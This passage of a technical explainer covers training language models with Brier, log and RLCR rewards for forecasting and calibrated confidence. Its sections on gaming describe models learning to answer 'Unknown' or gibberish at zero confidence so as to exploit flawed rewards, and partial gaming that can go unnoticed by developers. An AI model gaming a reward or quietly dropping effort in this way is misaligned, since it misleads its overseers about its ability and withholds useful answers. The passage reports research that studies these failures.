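The test used the "baseline score" of the forecasting platform Metaculus, which rescales the log score as $100\,(1+\log_2 p)$, where $p$ is the probability given to what happened. Always answering 50% scores 0, and perfect foresight scores 100. On questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament, training raised the model's average from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The typical (geometric mean) probability it gave to the actual outcome rose from 65% to 69%. A forecaster knowing nothing about the individual questions could have scored 22.3, nearly half of the trained model's score, by always answering 18.8%, the rate of "yes" outcomes in the previous tournament.

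Without the research and the tools for building distributions, the model gained only 3 points and never reached the full system's starting score of 38.6, so good evidence helped more than the training did. The trained model also made different errors from the leading models, so it was useful in combination with them. The best mix of five forecasts used two from the trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

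One weakness is that the training questions ran from August 2024 to December 2025, while the test questions came from the second quarter of 2025. The model could have learned facts about the test period from later training questions. The Polymarket study ruled this out by testing only on later questions. *Forecasting with RL*, a small public recipe from Thinking Machines, does the same. It trains on 1,024 prediction-market questions with a Brier reward and tests on 256 questions from events first recorded afterwards. The Brier score of Qwen3.8-27B fell from 0.200 to 0.171, and that of GLM-5.3 from 0.205 to 0.153. Always stating the training base rate would have scored 0.229. Although the reward was for accurate probabilities, hit rates rose too, from 72.9% to 75.3% for Qwen and from 72.5% to 78.3% for GLM.

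In its second run, described in Thinking Machines' *Training a Scalable Forecasting Agent (Guest Post with Mantic)* (2026), Mantic trained one model, Inkling 2 Small, to do both the research and the forecasting. The model could run code and search news, Wikipedia and economic data as they stood on the forecast date. Most of its questions had numerical answers, such as how many vessels Japan's Foreign Ministry would report as remaining in the Persian Gulf. The model answered with a probability distribution and was rewarded with that distribution's log score. Mantic generated a pool of 45,000 questions from the news because public platforms had too few suitable ones. Of roughly 848,000 numerical questions that resolved on three platforms in 2026, only about 3,900 remained after Mantic removed duplicates, sports, weather, crypto prices and trivia. On 200 later questions, the trained agent was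 about as accurate as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at its medium setting, at one fifteenth of the cost per forecast.

The post pays particular attention to how luck can favor an overconfident forecaster. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 90% will outscore one who says 70% about 70% of the time. Under the log score, the 90% forecast scores 0.25 higher when the event happens and 1.10 lower when it doesn't, so it scores 0.15 lower on average. Mantic simulated a similar case with a numerical question. The overconfident forecast scored higher in 60% of 250 trials, but the calibrated one scored 1.16 higher on average.

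Mantic's remedy was to mix two rewards. The first is the ordinary log score on the actual outcome. The second is the log score the forecast would earn on average if a reference forecast were correct. Mantic obtained the reference forecast by running several leading models on the same question. The second reward does not use the actual outcome, so luck in how the event turned out does not affect it.

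The mixture has a price, which follows from the proof for the log score. If the weights are $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$, the belief is $q$ and the reference is $r$, the best forecast is no longer $q$ but

$$p=\lambda q+(1-\lambda)r.$$

With equal weights, a model that estimates a 30% flood risk when the reference gives 20% gets the highest expected reward by stating 25%. This shift toward the reference helps as long as the reference is the better forecaster. But if the model has learned something that the reference doesn't reflect, it gets a higher expected reward by including only part of that information in its forecast.

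### Collapse to 50%

In one experiment, Levy trained models on resolved questions from Metaculus and another platform, Manifold. The models could read old versions of Wikipedia articles, and the real outcomes determined the reward. They ended up hedging by answering 50% to every question, for a Brier score of 0.25. The reward does not favour this, because a model that knows nothing about individual questions would score better by stating the base rate, unless exactly half of the events happen.

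Levy's explanation is that single outcomes were too noisy for training on this scale. The test that turned mathematics answers into random draws supports this. Over repeated runs, models trained on the draws got about 65% of the original problems right, compared with 75% for models trained on the true answers. Training on format alone, which gave no information about the answers, reached 67.5%, so the noisy reward was if anything slightly worse. But these runs used only 512 examples. Levy also added a note in October 2026 regretting that the outcome-based experiments had kept GRPO's division by the standard deviation, and saying that this weakens their results. The collapse is therefore poor evidence against the Brier score itself.

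Training on Polymarket prices instead of outcomes worked much better, measured by its own reward. Levy used the 512 most-traded markets and the log score, and gave each model a few paragraphs of background. The average reward rose from −1.66 to −0.42 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from about −1.0 to −0.41 for the 7-billion-parameter model. Since models of different sizes ended at about the same level, Levy concluded that the background text limited them all.

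A later post by Levy, *we should be scaling rl on forecasting*, reports that models trained on market prices did poorly on other kinds of questions. Levy guesses that heavily traded questions attract so much commentary that a model learns to find someone else's forecast instead of making its own. Levy went back to training on real outcomes with a much larger model, DeepSeek V3.1, dropped the division by the standard deviation, and provided search tools that hid everything published after the forecast date. This time the models did not collapse, and their Brier score on 100 Metaculus questions from spring 2026 was still improving after several thousand dollars of training. Levy changed the tools and the training questions along the way, so the improvement cannot be credited to any single change.

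Levy also found that sampling many forecasts per question can hurt small models. A large enough group nearly always contains both a 0% and a 100% forecast, and one of the two will get the best reward. Asking when something will happen, instead of whether it will happen by a date, reduces the problem because a lucky extreme guess is less likely to match the exact outcome.

### Where AI forecasters stand in late 2026

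The best AI systems now forecast about as well as skilled people. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters at Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance ($p = 0.935$). The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot individually. In the Metaculus Cup, which is open to everyone, two AI systems, one of them Mantic's, finished ahead of all 600-plus human entrants in summer 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute announced in July that AI agents were statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on another benchmark, ForecastBench (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*).

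It is unclear from these results how much proper scoring rewards contributed. Mantic's system already beat most professionals in the fall 2025 Metaculus Cup, when it used models not trained specifically to forecast. Much of the progress has come from better general models, better research tools and combining several forecasts.

### What a proper score leaves open

The proofs show that a forecaster does best by stating its belief, but the belief can be badly wrong. In one of Levy's examples, a model had to estimate whether a ceasefire between Israel and Iran would break by July 11, 2025. The background text, which another model had written, wrongly implied that the market had already resolved to "yes". The trained model answered 100%, while the market price was below 1%. A scoring rule can penalize such a forecast afterwards but cannot correct the information behind it.

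A proper score also does not ensure discrimination. In the expected Brier reward, $-q(1-q)-(p-q)^2$, honesty removes only the second term. The first improves only when the forecaster finds evidence that separates risky cases from safe ones. The base-rate forecaster in the river town already reports its probabilities honestly, but learning to tell the 30% days from the 2% days would improve its Brier score from 0.134 to 0.115. That gain of 0.02 per day is small compared with the random variation in daily scores, and it takes roughly 90 days to reach twice its standard error. A model can therefore learn the base rate quickly and then improve little for a long time.

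A third gap arises because training stops long before the optimum. Gao and colleagues found that on one of their four combinations of model and task, Brier training also drove confidence to extremes, while the log score did so less and gave better results. A likely reason is that the Brier score only weakly corrects a model that is already very sure. Suppose a model computes a raw score $z$ and converts it into a probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The slope of the penalty with respect to $z$ is $2(p-y)\,p(1-p)$ for the Brier score and $p-y$ for the log score. If a model gives an event a 99% chance and it doesn't happen, these slopes are about 0.02 and 0.99, so the log score's correction is about fifty times as large. This also makes the log score more sensitive to a freak event or a wrongly recorded outcome. Antunes and colleagues add the two scores together for this reason.

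Calibration can also fail to carry over to new kinds of questions. *SanSi* (Gan, Lee and Kang, 2026) trained models to choose among listed options, using the sum of the log and Brier scores. The larger model had a calibration error of 0.046 on new questions from the sources it had trained on, but 0.106 on harder or reworded versions of familiar tasks. The smaller model gave at least 90% confidence to about a fifth of its wrong answers.

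## Rewarding an answer and a stated confidence together

The Brier and log scores apply directly to questions that come with a list of possible outcomes, such as whether a river will flood. A question like who will become Ukraine's next prime minister has no such list, so the model has to think of the candidates itself. A full forecast would be a long list of names with probabilities, but researchers usually settle for one answer and one confidence, such as "Yulia Svyrydenko, 60%". The reward should then be highest, on average, when the model gives the most likely answer and states its honest confidence. Some rewards always favor honest confidence but can also favor a less likely answer.

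### The RLCR reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed RLCR, which adds the negative Brier score of the stated confidence to the correctness reward. If $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the confidence, the reward is

$$R = z-(c-z)^2.$$

A right answer earns $1-(1-c)^2$ and a wrong one earns $-c^2$. If the answer is right with probability $p$, the expected reward is

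$$p\,[1-(1-c)^2]-(1-p)\,c^2 = 2pc-c^2 = p^2-(p-c)^2.$$

The last term penalizes misstated confidence and is zero when $c=p$. The expected reward is then $p^2$, which grows with $p$, so an answer more likely to be correct always has a higher expected reward. On a day with a 30% flood risk, "no flood, 70%" has an expected reward of 0.49, "no flood, 99%" has 0.41, and "flood, 30%" has 0.09. Under the plain correctness reward, the first two would both have an expected reward of 0.7.

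### When a deliberately wrong answer pays

The correctness term is essential because, with the Brier score alone, a model can earn the maximum reward by writing gibberish and giving it 0% confidence. If an answer has probability $p$ of being correct and the model honestly states that probability, the expected reward is $-p(1-p)$. This reaches its maximum of zero when the answer is certain to be right or certain to be wrong, and an answer that is certain to be wrong is easier to produce. The model can exploit this because it chooses the answer whose probability it states. It couldn't do so when forecasting a flood, because the question fixes the event.

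RLCR's correctness term adds $p$ to $-p(1-p)$, which gives $p^2$ and removes the incentive. Adding the same term to the log score fails. The expected reward for an honest answer is then

$$p+p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p),$$

which at $p=0.5$ is $0.5-0.693$, or about −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence earns 0, so a model with an even chance of being right does better by not trying. Doubling the Brier term creates the same problem.

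| Chance that the best answer is right | RLCR | Correctness + doubled Brier | Correctness + log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

The table gives the expected reward for the best answer with honest confidence. Giving up earns 0 in every column, so it is the better choice when confidence is below 50% with the doubled Brier term and below about 65% with the log score.

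Damani and colleagues derive how large the bonus for a right answer has to be. At any confidence $c$, it must be at least the amount by which the scoring rule penalizes a right answer more than a wrong one. For the Brier score this amount is $(1-c)^2-c^2=1-2c$, which never exceeds 1, so a bonus of 1 is just enough. For the log score it is $\ln\frac{1-c}{c}$, which grows without limit as $c$ approaches zero, so no finite bonus is enough.

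Tan and colleagues extend the analysis to any reward that pays $f(c)$ for a right answer and $g(c)$ for a wrong one. They call a reward "non-hackable" if it encourages both honest confidence and best effort, and they prove that a smooth reward has this property exactly when it meets three conditions:

1. The slopes of the two functions satisfy $\dfrac{f'(c)}{c-1}=\dfrac{g'(c)}{c}=h(c)$ for some function $h$.
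2. $h(c)$ is never positive.
3. As $c$ approaches zero, $f(c)$ is at least as large as $g(c)$.

The first two conditions ensure that no stated confidence earns a higher expected reward than the honest one, $p$. They make the slope of the expected reward with respect to the stated confidence $c$ equal to $(c-p)\,h(c)$, where $h$ is never positive, so the expected reward never falls as $c$ rises towards $p$ and never rises as $c$ moves past it. If $h$ is negative everywhere, $p$ is the only best choice. The correctness reward has $h=0$ and meets the conditions only weakly, because every stated confidence earns the same expected reward.

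The third condition concerns effort. When the confidence is honest, the expected reward changes with $p$ at the rate $f(p)-g(p)$, so trying harder raises the expected reward as long as a right answer earns more than a wrong one at the same confidence. This gap never shrinks as confidence rises, so checking it at zero is enough. RLCR only just passes, since $f$ and $g$ are both 0 there. The doubled Brier term fails, since a right answer at zero confidence earns −1 and a wrong one earns 0.

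A simple way to make the log score safe is to limit how low the confidence can go and shrink the log term. Tan and colleagues let their models state confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100 and converted it to a probability between 1/202 and 201/202. With that range, multiplying the log term by $1/\ln 202$, or about 0.19, removes the incentive to give up.

### Gaming in training

Damani and colleagues first tested for the danger in a guessing game. A model saw between zero and five draws from a distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. The instructions also allowed it to answer "−1" with zero confidence. Training with the correctness reward plus the log score made the model answer "−1" nearly every time. Its accuracy and calibration error were both zero, so a developer who checked only calibration would have missed the failure. The RLCR model kept guessing and was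 right 34.4% of the time, with a calibration error of 0.02.

They also used the Brier score alone to further train a model that had already learned to answer questions. The model ended up giving empty or trivial answers at zero confidence. This didn't happen when they applied the reward only to the part of the response after the answer, because training then had no influence on the answer.

The game's design strongly encouraged the model to give up, and Damani and colleagues saw no gaming of the reward when they tried the log version on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. Tan and colleagues did find gaming on ordinary question sets. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B, a small open-weight model, with different rewards and measured its accuracy. One set was a version of HotpotQA with two source paragraphs removed from each question, which makes the question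 harder if those paragraphs were relevant. Another was DeepMath, a set of mathematics problems.

| Accuracy after training | HotpotQA with gaps, easy | Medium | Hard | DeepMath, easy | Original HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% | 65.7% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% | 65.0% |
| Correctness + doubled Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 65.1% |
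| Correctness + log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 64.7% |
| Correctness + reduced log score | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% | 53.3% | 65.4% |

With the doubled Brier term, the model lost about 16% of its right answers on easy questions, 45% on medium ones and 54% on hard ones. This fits the theory, which predicts that the model stops attempting an answer when it is unlikely to be right. At the end of training, some responses were just "Unknown" with confidence 0. The log score, which has the higher break-even point, reduced the number of right answers even more.

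The results also show that a faulty reward does not always lead a model to game it. On the original HotpotQA, where the model got about a third of the questions wrong, neither faulty reward reduced accuracy by much. Tan and colleagues leave open when gaming appears. Damani and colleagues, who used a model with 7 billion parameters, more than twice as many as Qwen 2.5 3B, suspect that it depends on the data and the size of the model. Partial gaming may be more troublesome in practice than full gaming, because a model that gives up only on hard questions can still improve its overall accuracy during training, and its developers may never notice the problem.

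### What RLCR achieved

In their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. A third of the questions came with both of the paragraphs needed to answer them, a third with only one, and a third with neither. The model answered each question, analysed what might be wrong with its answer, and then stated its confidence. They tested it on 1,000 new HotpotQA questions, each with both paragraphs, and on six datasets it had not been trained on, covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

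The researchers compared RLCR with correctness training alone and with correctness training plus a separate classifier. The classifier was a second 7-billion-parameter model that read the question, reasoning and answer and learned to predict whether the answer was right. They trained one version with a log-type loss and another with the Brier score. They also tried a much simpler linear probe, which predicts correctness from the answering model's internal activity. AUC measures how well the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

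| | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUC | Unfamiliar tasks: accuracy | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| + log-loss classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| + Brier classifier | 63.0% | 0.09 | 0.65 | 53.9% | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| + linear probe | 63.0% | 0.10 | 0.55 | 53.9% | 0.38 | 0.53 |
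| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR cut the calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.03 and lost less than a percentage point of accuracy. The correctness-trained model gave almost all its answers a confidence above 90%. A model that is nearly certain of every answer should have a calibration error close to its error rate, and this model's error rate was also 0.37.

Part of this improvement is easy to get, because a model that gave 63% confidence for every answer would have almost no calibration error, like the base-rate forecaster in the river town. Its Brier score would be about 0.23, compared with 0.37 for the correctness-trained model and 0.21 for RLCR. Most of the gain in the Brier score therefore corresponds to lowering confidence overall. The rest comes from giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, which matters more to someone deciding which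 answers to trust. The AUC of 0.69 shows that RLCR made moderate progress on this.

RLCR's advantage over the classifiers is clearest on unfamiliar tasks, and clearer in AUC than in calibration error, where the better classifier came close. When Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics instead, the classifiers separated right from wrong answers better than RLCR did on mathematics tests (AUC 0.78 against 0.67), with the same calibration error of 0.10. RLCR was again slightly ahead on unfamiliar tasks. It also needs only one model instead of two.

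A calibration error of 0.21 is still large for anyone acting on the stated confidence. RLCR's confidences were also inconsistent on unfamiliar questions. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to the same question and added up the average confidence given to each distinct answer. If only one answer can be right, the total should not exceed 100%. The total stayed close to 100% on HotpotQA but often exceeded it elsewhere, though less than after correctness training. This inconsistency matters to a user who needs the probability of the second or third most likely outcome, which a single answer with a single confidence does not provide.

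The reward did more than the written analysis to improve calibration. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09. When they had the model trained for correctness write an analysis, its error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

RLCR does not always preserve accuracy this well. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) used it to train three models on mathematics problems. All three were less accurate than with correctness training: 54.8% versus 56.9% for Qwen2.5-7B, 66.0% versus 66.6% for Qwen3-8B, and 52.1% versus 59.5% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Calibration improved for all three. The proof that better answers receive a higher reward applies to the best possible policy, and a model partway through training can fall short of that policy.

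Lee and Lee propose asking for a second confidence, in the reasoning itself. Their reward penalizes a right answer if the two confidences differ and a wrong answer if confidence in the reasoning was high. This recovered most of the lost accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B (56.5%) and the Llama model (56.7%), but only about a fifth of the small loss for Qwen3-8B (66.1%). Calibration error fell further for all three. The method achieves this with a reward that no longer favors complete honesty. If both penalties have weight $\lambda$ and the model chooses both confidences freely, the best confidence to state in the answer works out at

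$$c=\frac{p}{1+\lambda p(1-p)}.$$

With $\lambda=1$, a model with a 50% chance of being right maximizes its expected reward by reporting 40% confidence. This may help correct an initially overconfident model, but it would make a well-calibrated one underconfident.

### "Unknown" as a hedge

In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) applied this kind of reward to forecasting. They had one language model write questions from about 248,000 news articles and another filter them, which left about 52,000 questions with short answers, mostly the names of people and places. One reason to prefer open questions is that luck matters less, since a model that reasons carelessly will rarely name the right person, such as the next prime minister.

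They trained Qwen3-8B with three rewards and compared the results on 207 later questions. The first was correctness alone. The second was what they call the Brier score, adapted for open answers, which is identical to RLCR's whole reward. The third added another point for a right answer:

$$R = z+\left[z-(c-z)^2\right].$$

Rewarding correctness alone produced a negative average on the paper's Brier score, which is worse than the zero a model would get by always stating zero confidence. The RLCR reward corrected the stated confidence but improved accuracy less than the third reward, which adds an accuracy term. RLCR also led the model to answer "Unknown" with near-zero confidence in about 40% of samples. The third reward reduced this share to about 4%, produced the highest accuracy of the three, and matched RLCR's Brier score on these questions.

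Answering "Unknown" is a form of hedging. It avoids any penalty and is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help a decision-maker, who could at least prepare for a named candidate with a 10% chance.

With RLCR, an honest guess always has a higher expected reward than "Unknown", which gets 0, but on hard questions the difference is tiny. If the best guess has a 10% chance of being right, its expected reward is $p^2=0.01$. The extra accuracy term raises this to $p+p^2=0.11$. Chandak and colleagues conclude that the small reward for correct guesses at low confidence discouraged the model from exploring.

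A model may learn the wrong habit even from a reward whose optimum is right. The expected RLCR reward, $2pc-c^2$, is negative whenever the stated confidence $c$ is more than twice the true probability $p$. A model that says 25% when its chance of being right is 10% loses 0.0125 on average and would do better to say "Unknown". Overconfident models can therefore learn to stop guessing before they learn to guess with the right confidence. With the extra term, a guess with a 10% chance of being right beats "Unknown" at any stated confidence up to about 43%.

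Second, a group of sampled answers often contains no correct answer. Chandak and colleagues sampled eight answers per question. If each is a guess with an independent 10% chance of being right, all eight are wrong 43% of the time. When some of a group's answers are "Unknown" and the rest are wrong guesses, "Unknown" has the highest reward, so GRPO makes it more likely. The reward for a correct guess at 10% confidence has to offset all these cases. That reward is 0.19 under RLCR and 1.19 with the extra term.

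The third reward still makes honest confidence optimal. Apart from its scale, it is RLCR with half the weight on the Brier term. It comfortably meets the conditions of Tan and colleagues, because at zero confidence a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0.

Chandak and colleagues used it to train their final model, OpenForecaster-8B. They added 2,000 yes/no questions, scored with the ordinary Brier score, because training on open questions alone had not improved yes/no forecasts. On 302 open questions about events from May to August 2025, the model had a better Brier score than the much larger gpt-oss-120b. Its calibration also improved on factual knowledge and science tests unrelated to forecasting.

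### From overconfident to underconfident rewards

Rewards with the same optimum can differ in which mistakes they penalize most before the model reaches it. Tan and colleagues say that a reward has an overconfidence bias if overstating the confidence always loses less reward than understating it by the same amount, and an underconfidence bias if it always loses more. RLCR has neither bias, because its penalty, $(p-c)^2$, is the same in both directions.

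On the overconfident side, they define a family of rewards with an adjustable number $k$:

$$f(c)=\frac{(k+1)\ln(ck+1)-ck}{D},\qquad g(c)=\frac{\ln(ck+1)-ck}{D},$$

where $D=(k+1)\ln(k+1)-k$. As $k$ approaches zero this becomes RLCR, and as $k$ grows it approaches the correctness reward. A similar family runs from RLCR to the underconfident end, where they place a "Brier-log hybrid" with $f(c)=c$ and $g(c)=c+\ln(1-c)$. The hybrid resembles a half-strength RLCR reward at low confidence and the log score at high confidence.

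These formulas give the following figures for an answer with a 70% chance of being right. The last column instead gives the expected reward for an honest guess with a 10% chance.

| | Cost of saying 90% instead of 70% | Cost of saying 50% instead of 70% | Reward for an honest 10% guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 | 0.100 |
| Overconfident family, $k=1000$ | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.062 |
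| RLCR | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.010 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.130 | 0.047 | 0.005 |

Tan and colleagues trained three small models with eight rewards along this range and measured the difference between accuracy and average confidence. The models generally became less overconfident as the reward moved towards the underconfident end. On BigMath, another set of mathematics problems, correctness training left models the most overconfident and the reward with $k=1000$ left them slightly less so, while RLCR and the hybrid produced well-calibrated models. The one exception was Qwen 3 4B on DeepMath, where many badly formatted answers distorted the results.

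The small size of the penalties may be part of the explanation, along with the direction of the bias. The penalties in the $k=1000$ row are only about 10% and 15% of RLCR's, so this reward does little to correct errors of either kind. Models that start out overconfident would tend to stay that way even if these small penalties were symmetric.

A strong penalty for overconfidence can also reduce accuracy. The hybrid meets all three conditions for a reward that cannot be gamed, and on most question sets it reduced accuracy only slightly. On DeepMath, however, Qwen 2.5 3B got only 33% of the easy problems right after training with the hybrid, compared with 51% for RLCR and 53% for correctness alone. One possible reason is the hybrid's low reward for uncertain guesses. An honest guess with a 10% chance of being right receives about half as much reward under the hybrid as under RLCR, and RLCR's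 reward for such guesses was already so low that Chandak and colleagues' model often answered "Unknown".

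## How the training algorithm can distort an honest reward

The proofs for the Brier and log scores show which forecast earns the most on average. A model learns to make that forecast only if the training algorithm maximizes the average reward, and standard GRPO does not. It divides each reward by a number that depends on how the event turned out, which can turn an honest reward into one that favors overconfidence.

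### One extra division

Suppose the flood question is asked on a day with a 30% risk, and the four sampled forecasts are 10%, 20%, 30% and 60%. Standard GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each score, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which measures the spread of the four scores. The table shows the advantages with and without this division, using the negative Brier score as the reward.

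| Forecast | Score minus average, dry day | Score minus average, flood day | Average over many days, no division | Average over many days, with division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.115 | −0.285 | −0.005 | +0.22 |
| 20% | +0.085 | −0.115 | +0.025 | +0.28 |
| 30% | +0.035 | +0.035 | +0.035 | +0.22 |
| 60% | −0.235 | +0.365 | −0.055 | −0.73 |

Without division by the standard deviation, the honest 30% forecast has the highest average advantage. With it, the 20% forecast has the highest, and the 10% forecast does as well as the 30% one. This is because the four scores have a larger standard deviation on a flood day (0.239) than on a dry day (0.139). The division therefore shrinks the advantages more on flood days, so each flood day counts 58% as much as a dry one.

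The effect is most extreme with two forecasts per question. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that the division then keeps only the sign of the difference between the two rewards. If one forecast is 30% and the other 0%, the 0% forecast wins on every dry day and loses on every flood day, always by the same amount. Training favors it because it wins 70% of the time, even though its losses were much larger than its wins before the division.

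On a mathematics problem, every attempt faces the same correct answer, so dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards changes how much the problem counts but not which answer is best. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, for 0/1 rewards and large groups, a small improvement on a problem the model solves with probability $p$ gets weight $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. This weight is 2 at a 50% success rate and about 10 at 1% or 99%, so very hard and very easy problems count about five times as much as medium ones. In forecasting, however, the same question can have either outcome, and the division gives the two outcomes different weights.

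### The reweighting formula

Let $q_k$ be the true probability of outcome $k$, and let $S(p,k)$ be a strictly proper score for the forecast $p$ when $k$ happens. Suppose something multiplies the score by a positive factor $w_k$ that depends on the outcome. The expected reward becomes

$$\sum_k q_k w_k\,S(p,k) = W\sum_k \tilde q_k\,S(p,k),\qquad \tilde q_k=\frac{w_k q_k}{W},\qquad W=\sum_j w_j q_j.$$

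The numbers $\tilde q_k$ add up to 1, so the sum on the right is what the forecast's expected score would be if the outcomes had probabilities $\tilde q_k$. Since the forecast does not affect $W$ and the score is strictly proper, the best report is $\tilde q$, the true probabilities reweighted by the factors. With two outcomes, the factors multiply the odds of the event by $w_1/w_0$.

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) credits this result to a 2011 paper by Gneiting and Ranjan and applies it to judging forecasters only after extreme events. If the river town checked its forecaster's record only on flood days, dry days would have a weight of zero, and the forecaster would score best by reporting a 100% chance of flooding every morning. Weighting scores by the money at stake changes the best-scoring report in the same way.

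For GRPO, the factor is one over the standard deviation of the rewards. In the flood example, the true odds are 3 to 7, or 0.43. Multiplying them by 0.139/0.239 gives odds of 0.25, or a probability of 19.9%, which is why the 20% forecast had the highest advantage in the table.

### A loop that ends at 0% or 100%

The weights depend on the model's current forecasts, so they change as it learns. Bereket and Leskovec (2025) showed in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that this creates a feedback loop. While a model's forecasts are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, the scores vary equally under either outcome and the division does no harm. Once the forecasts gather around the true probability, the division starts to favor more extreme ones, and this bias grows as the forecasts become more extreme.

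The size of the push follows from the slopes of the scoring rule. If the forecasts lie close together around $m$, the spread of their scores is roughly the spread of the forecasts times the slope of the score at $m$. For the Brier score, the slope has size $2(1-m)$ if the event happens and $2m$ if it does not. For the log score, the sizes are $1/m$ and $1/(1-m)$. The ratio is the same in both cases, and the odds that training now favors are

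$$\frac{\tilde q}{1-\tilde q}=\frac{q}{1-q}\times\frac{m}{1-m}.$$

Suppose the true risk is 30% and the model has learned to forecast about 30%. The formula squares the odds, so the best report becomes 15.5%. If the forecasts move there, the best report falls to 7.3%, and then to 3.3%. For an event with a 70% chance, the best report rises to 84.5%, then 92.7% and 96.7%. Only a chance of exactly 50% produces no push. Bereket and Leskovec conjectured that the problem affects strictly proper scores in general, and the calculation supports them, because every smooth strictly proper score has slopes in the ratio $(1-m):m$.

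The loop ends with forecasts near 0% for events that are less likely than not and near 100% for events that are more likely, which a correctness reward would also allow. In the river town, the risk is always below 50%, so a model trained this way would move towards the complacent forecaster even though its reward is a proper score.

Bereket and Leskovec tested this first on artificial data. They created 10,000 yes/no questions in 20 categories, each with its own rate of "yes" answers. They used a simple table instead of a language model, and it learned how often to state each percentage from 1% to 99% in each category. The reward was the log score. They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on results from a real experiment in which biologists had turned down the activity of individual genes in cells. The model had to state the probability that turning down a given gene would strongly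 affect a given pattern of gene activity. They tested it on genes whose results it had not seen in training.

| | Artificial data: ECE | AUC | Accuracy | Gene data: ECE | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 75% | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.040 | 0.72 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.038 | 0.72 | 67% |

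RLOO and PPO are RL methods that also compare each reward with an expected one but do not divide by the group's standard deviation. RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other answers in the group, and PPO subtracts a second model's estimate of the expected reward.

On the artificial data, the model trained with standard GRPO ended up predicting 1% for every category with a true rate below 50% and 99% for every category above it. These forecasts were right 75% of the time, 0.24 below the stated confidence, which matches the measured calibration error. The hit rate was the same as for the calibrated versions, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem. AUC fell because the model could no longer rank a 60% category below a 90% one.

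In the gene experiment, Bereket and Leskovec chose the best checkpoint for the other three methods and evaluated GRPO at the same step, although its reward on validation questions had begun to fall early in training. They did this to see how continued training affected GRPO. A developer who tracked the log score could have stopped sooner and gotten a less overconfident model, though it would probably also have learned less.

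### AlphaBet: the same test on world events

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, extended the analysis to questions with many possible outcomes and to a much larger model. AlphaBet is a method for training an agent that searches a news archive, reads articles, runs calculations and then gives a probability for each possible outcome. The agent forecasts the same event on several dates before the outcome is known, each time with access only to articles published by then. Each forecast gets its own Brier score, so a single outcome provides feedback on several forecasts.

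The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model with 106 billion parameters, on 3,965 event-date pairs from 1,028 Polymarket events. All the forecast dates fell after the model's release. They tested it on events from March to May 2026 in two question sets, Forecast-Dojo and FutureX. Their Brier score adds up the squared errors over all outcomes, so it runs from 0 to 2. On a yes/no question, it is twice the version used above.

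| | Forecast-Dojo: accuracy | Brier | FutureX: accuracy | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every outcome | 22.9% | 0.771 | 30.6% | 0.680 |
| GLM-4.5-Air before training | 41.6% | 0.731 | 51.3% | 0.612 |
| AlphaBet, one date per event | 47.2% | 0.668 | 53.2% | 0.540 |
| AlphaBet, several dates | 50.5% | 0.626 | 57.9% | 0.528 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 50.0% | 0.624 | 58.9% | 0.497 |

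Training on several dates brought the model close to Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger Anthropic model from February 2026. The crowd's forecasts were still better, with an average log score 0.40 higher on Forecast-Dojo. The advantage of training on several dates rather than one was largest for early forecasts. It was 0.072 in Brier score for forecasts made more than two weeks before an event closed, but only 0.017 for those made in the last three days. The single-date version was trained on about a quarter as many different situations, so part of the advantage may come from more varied training data.

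The researchers also let the agent keep a notebook from one date to the next, which made the results slightly worse. They suspect this is because each date has a separate reward, so the agent isn't rewarded for writing notes that improve its later forecasts.

### Missing evidence and misstated probabilities

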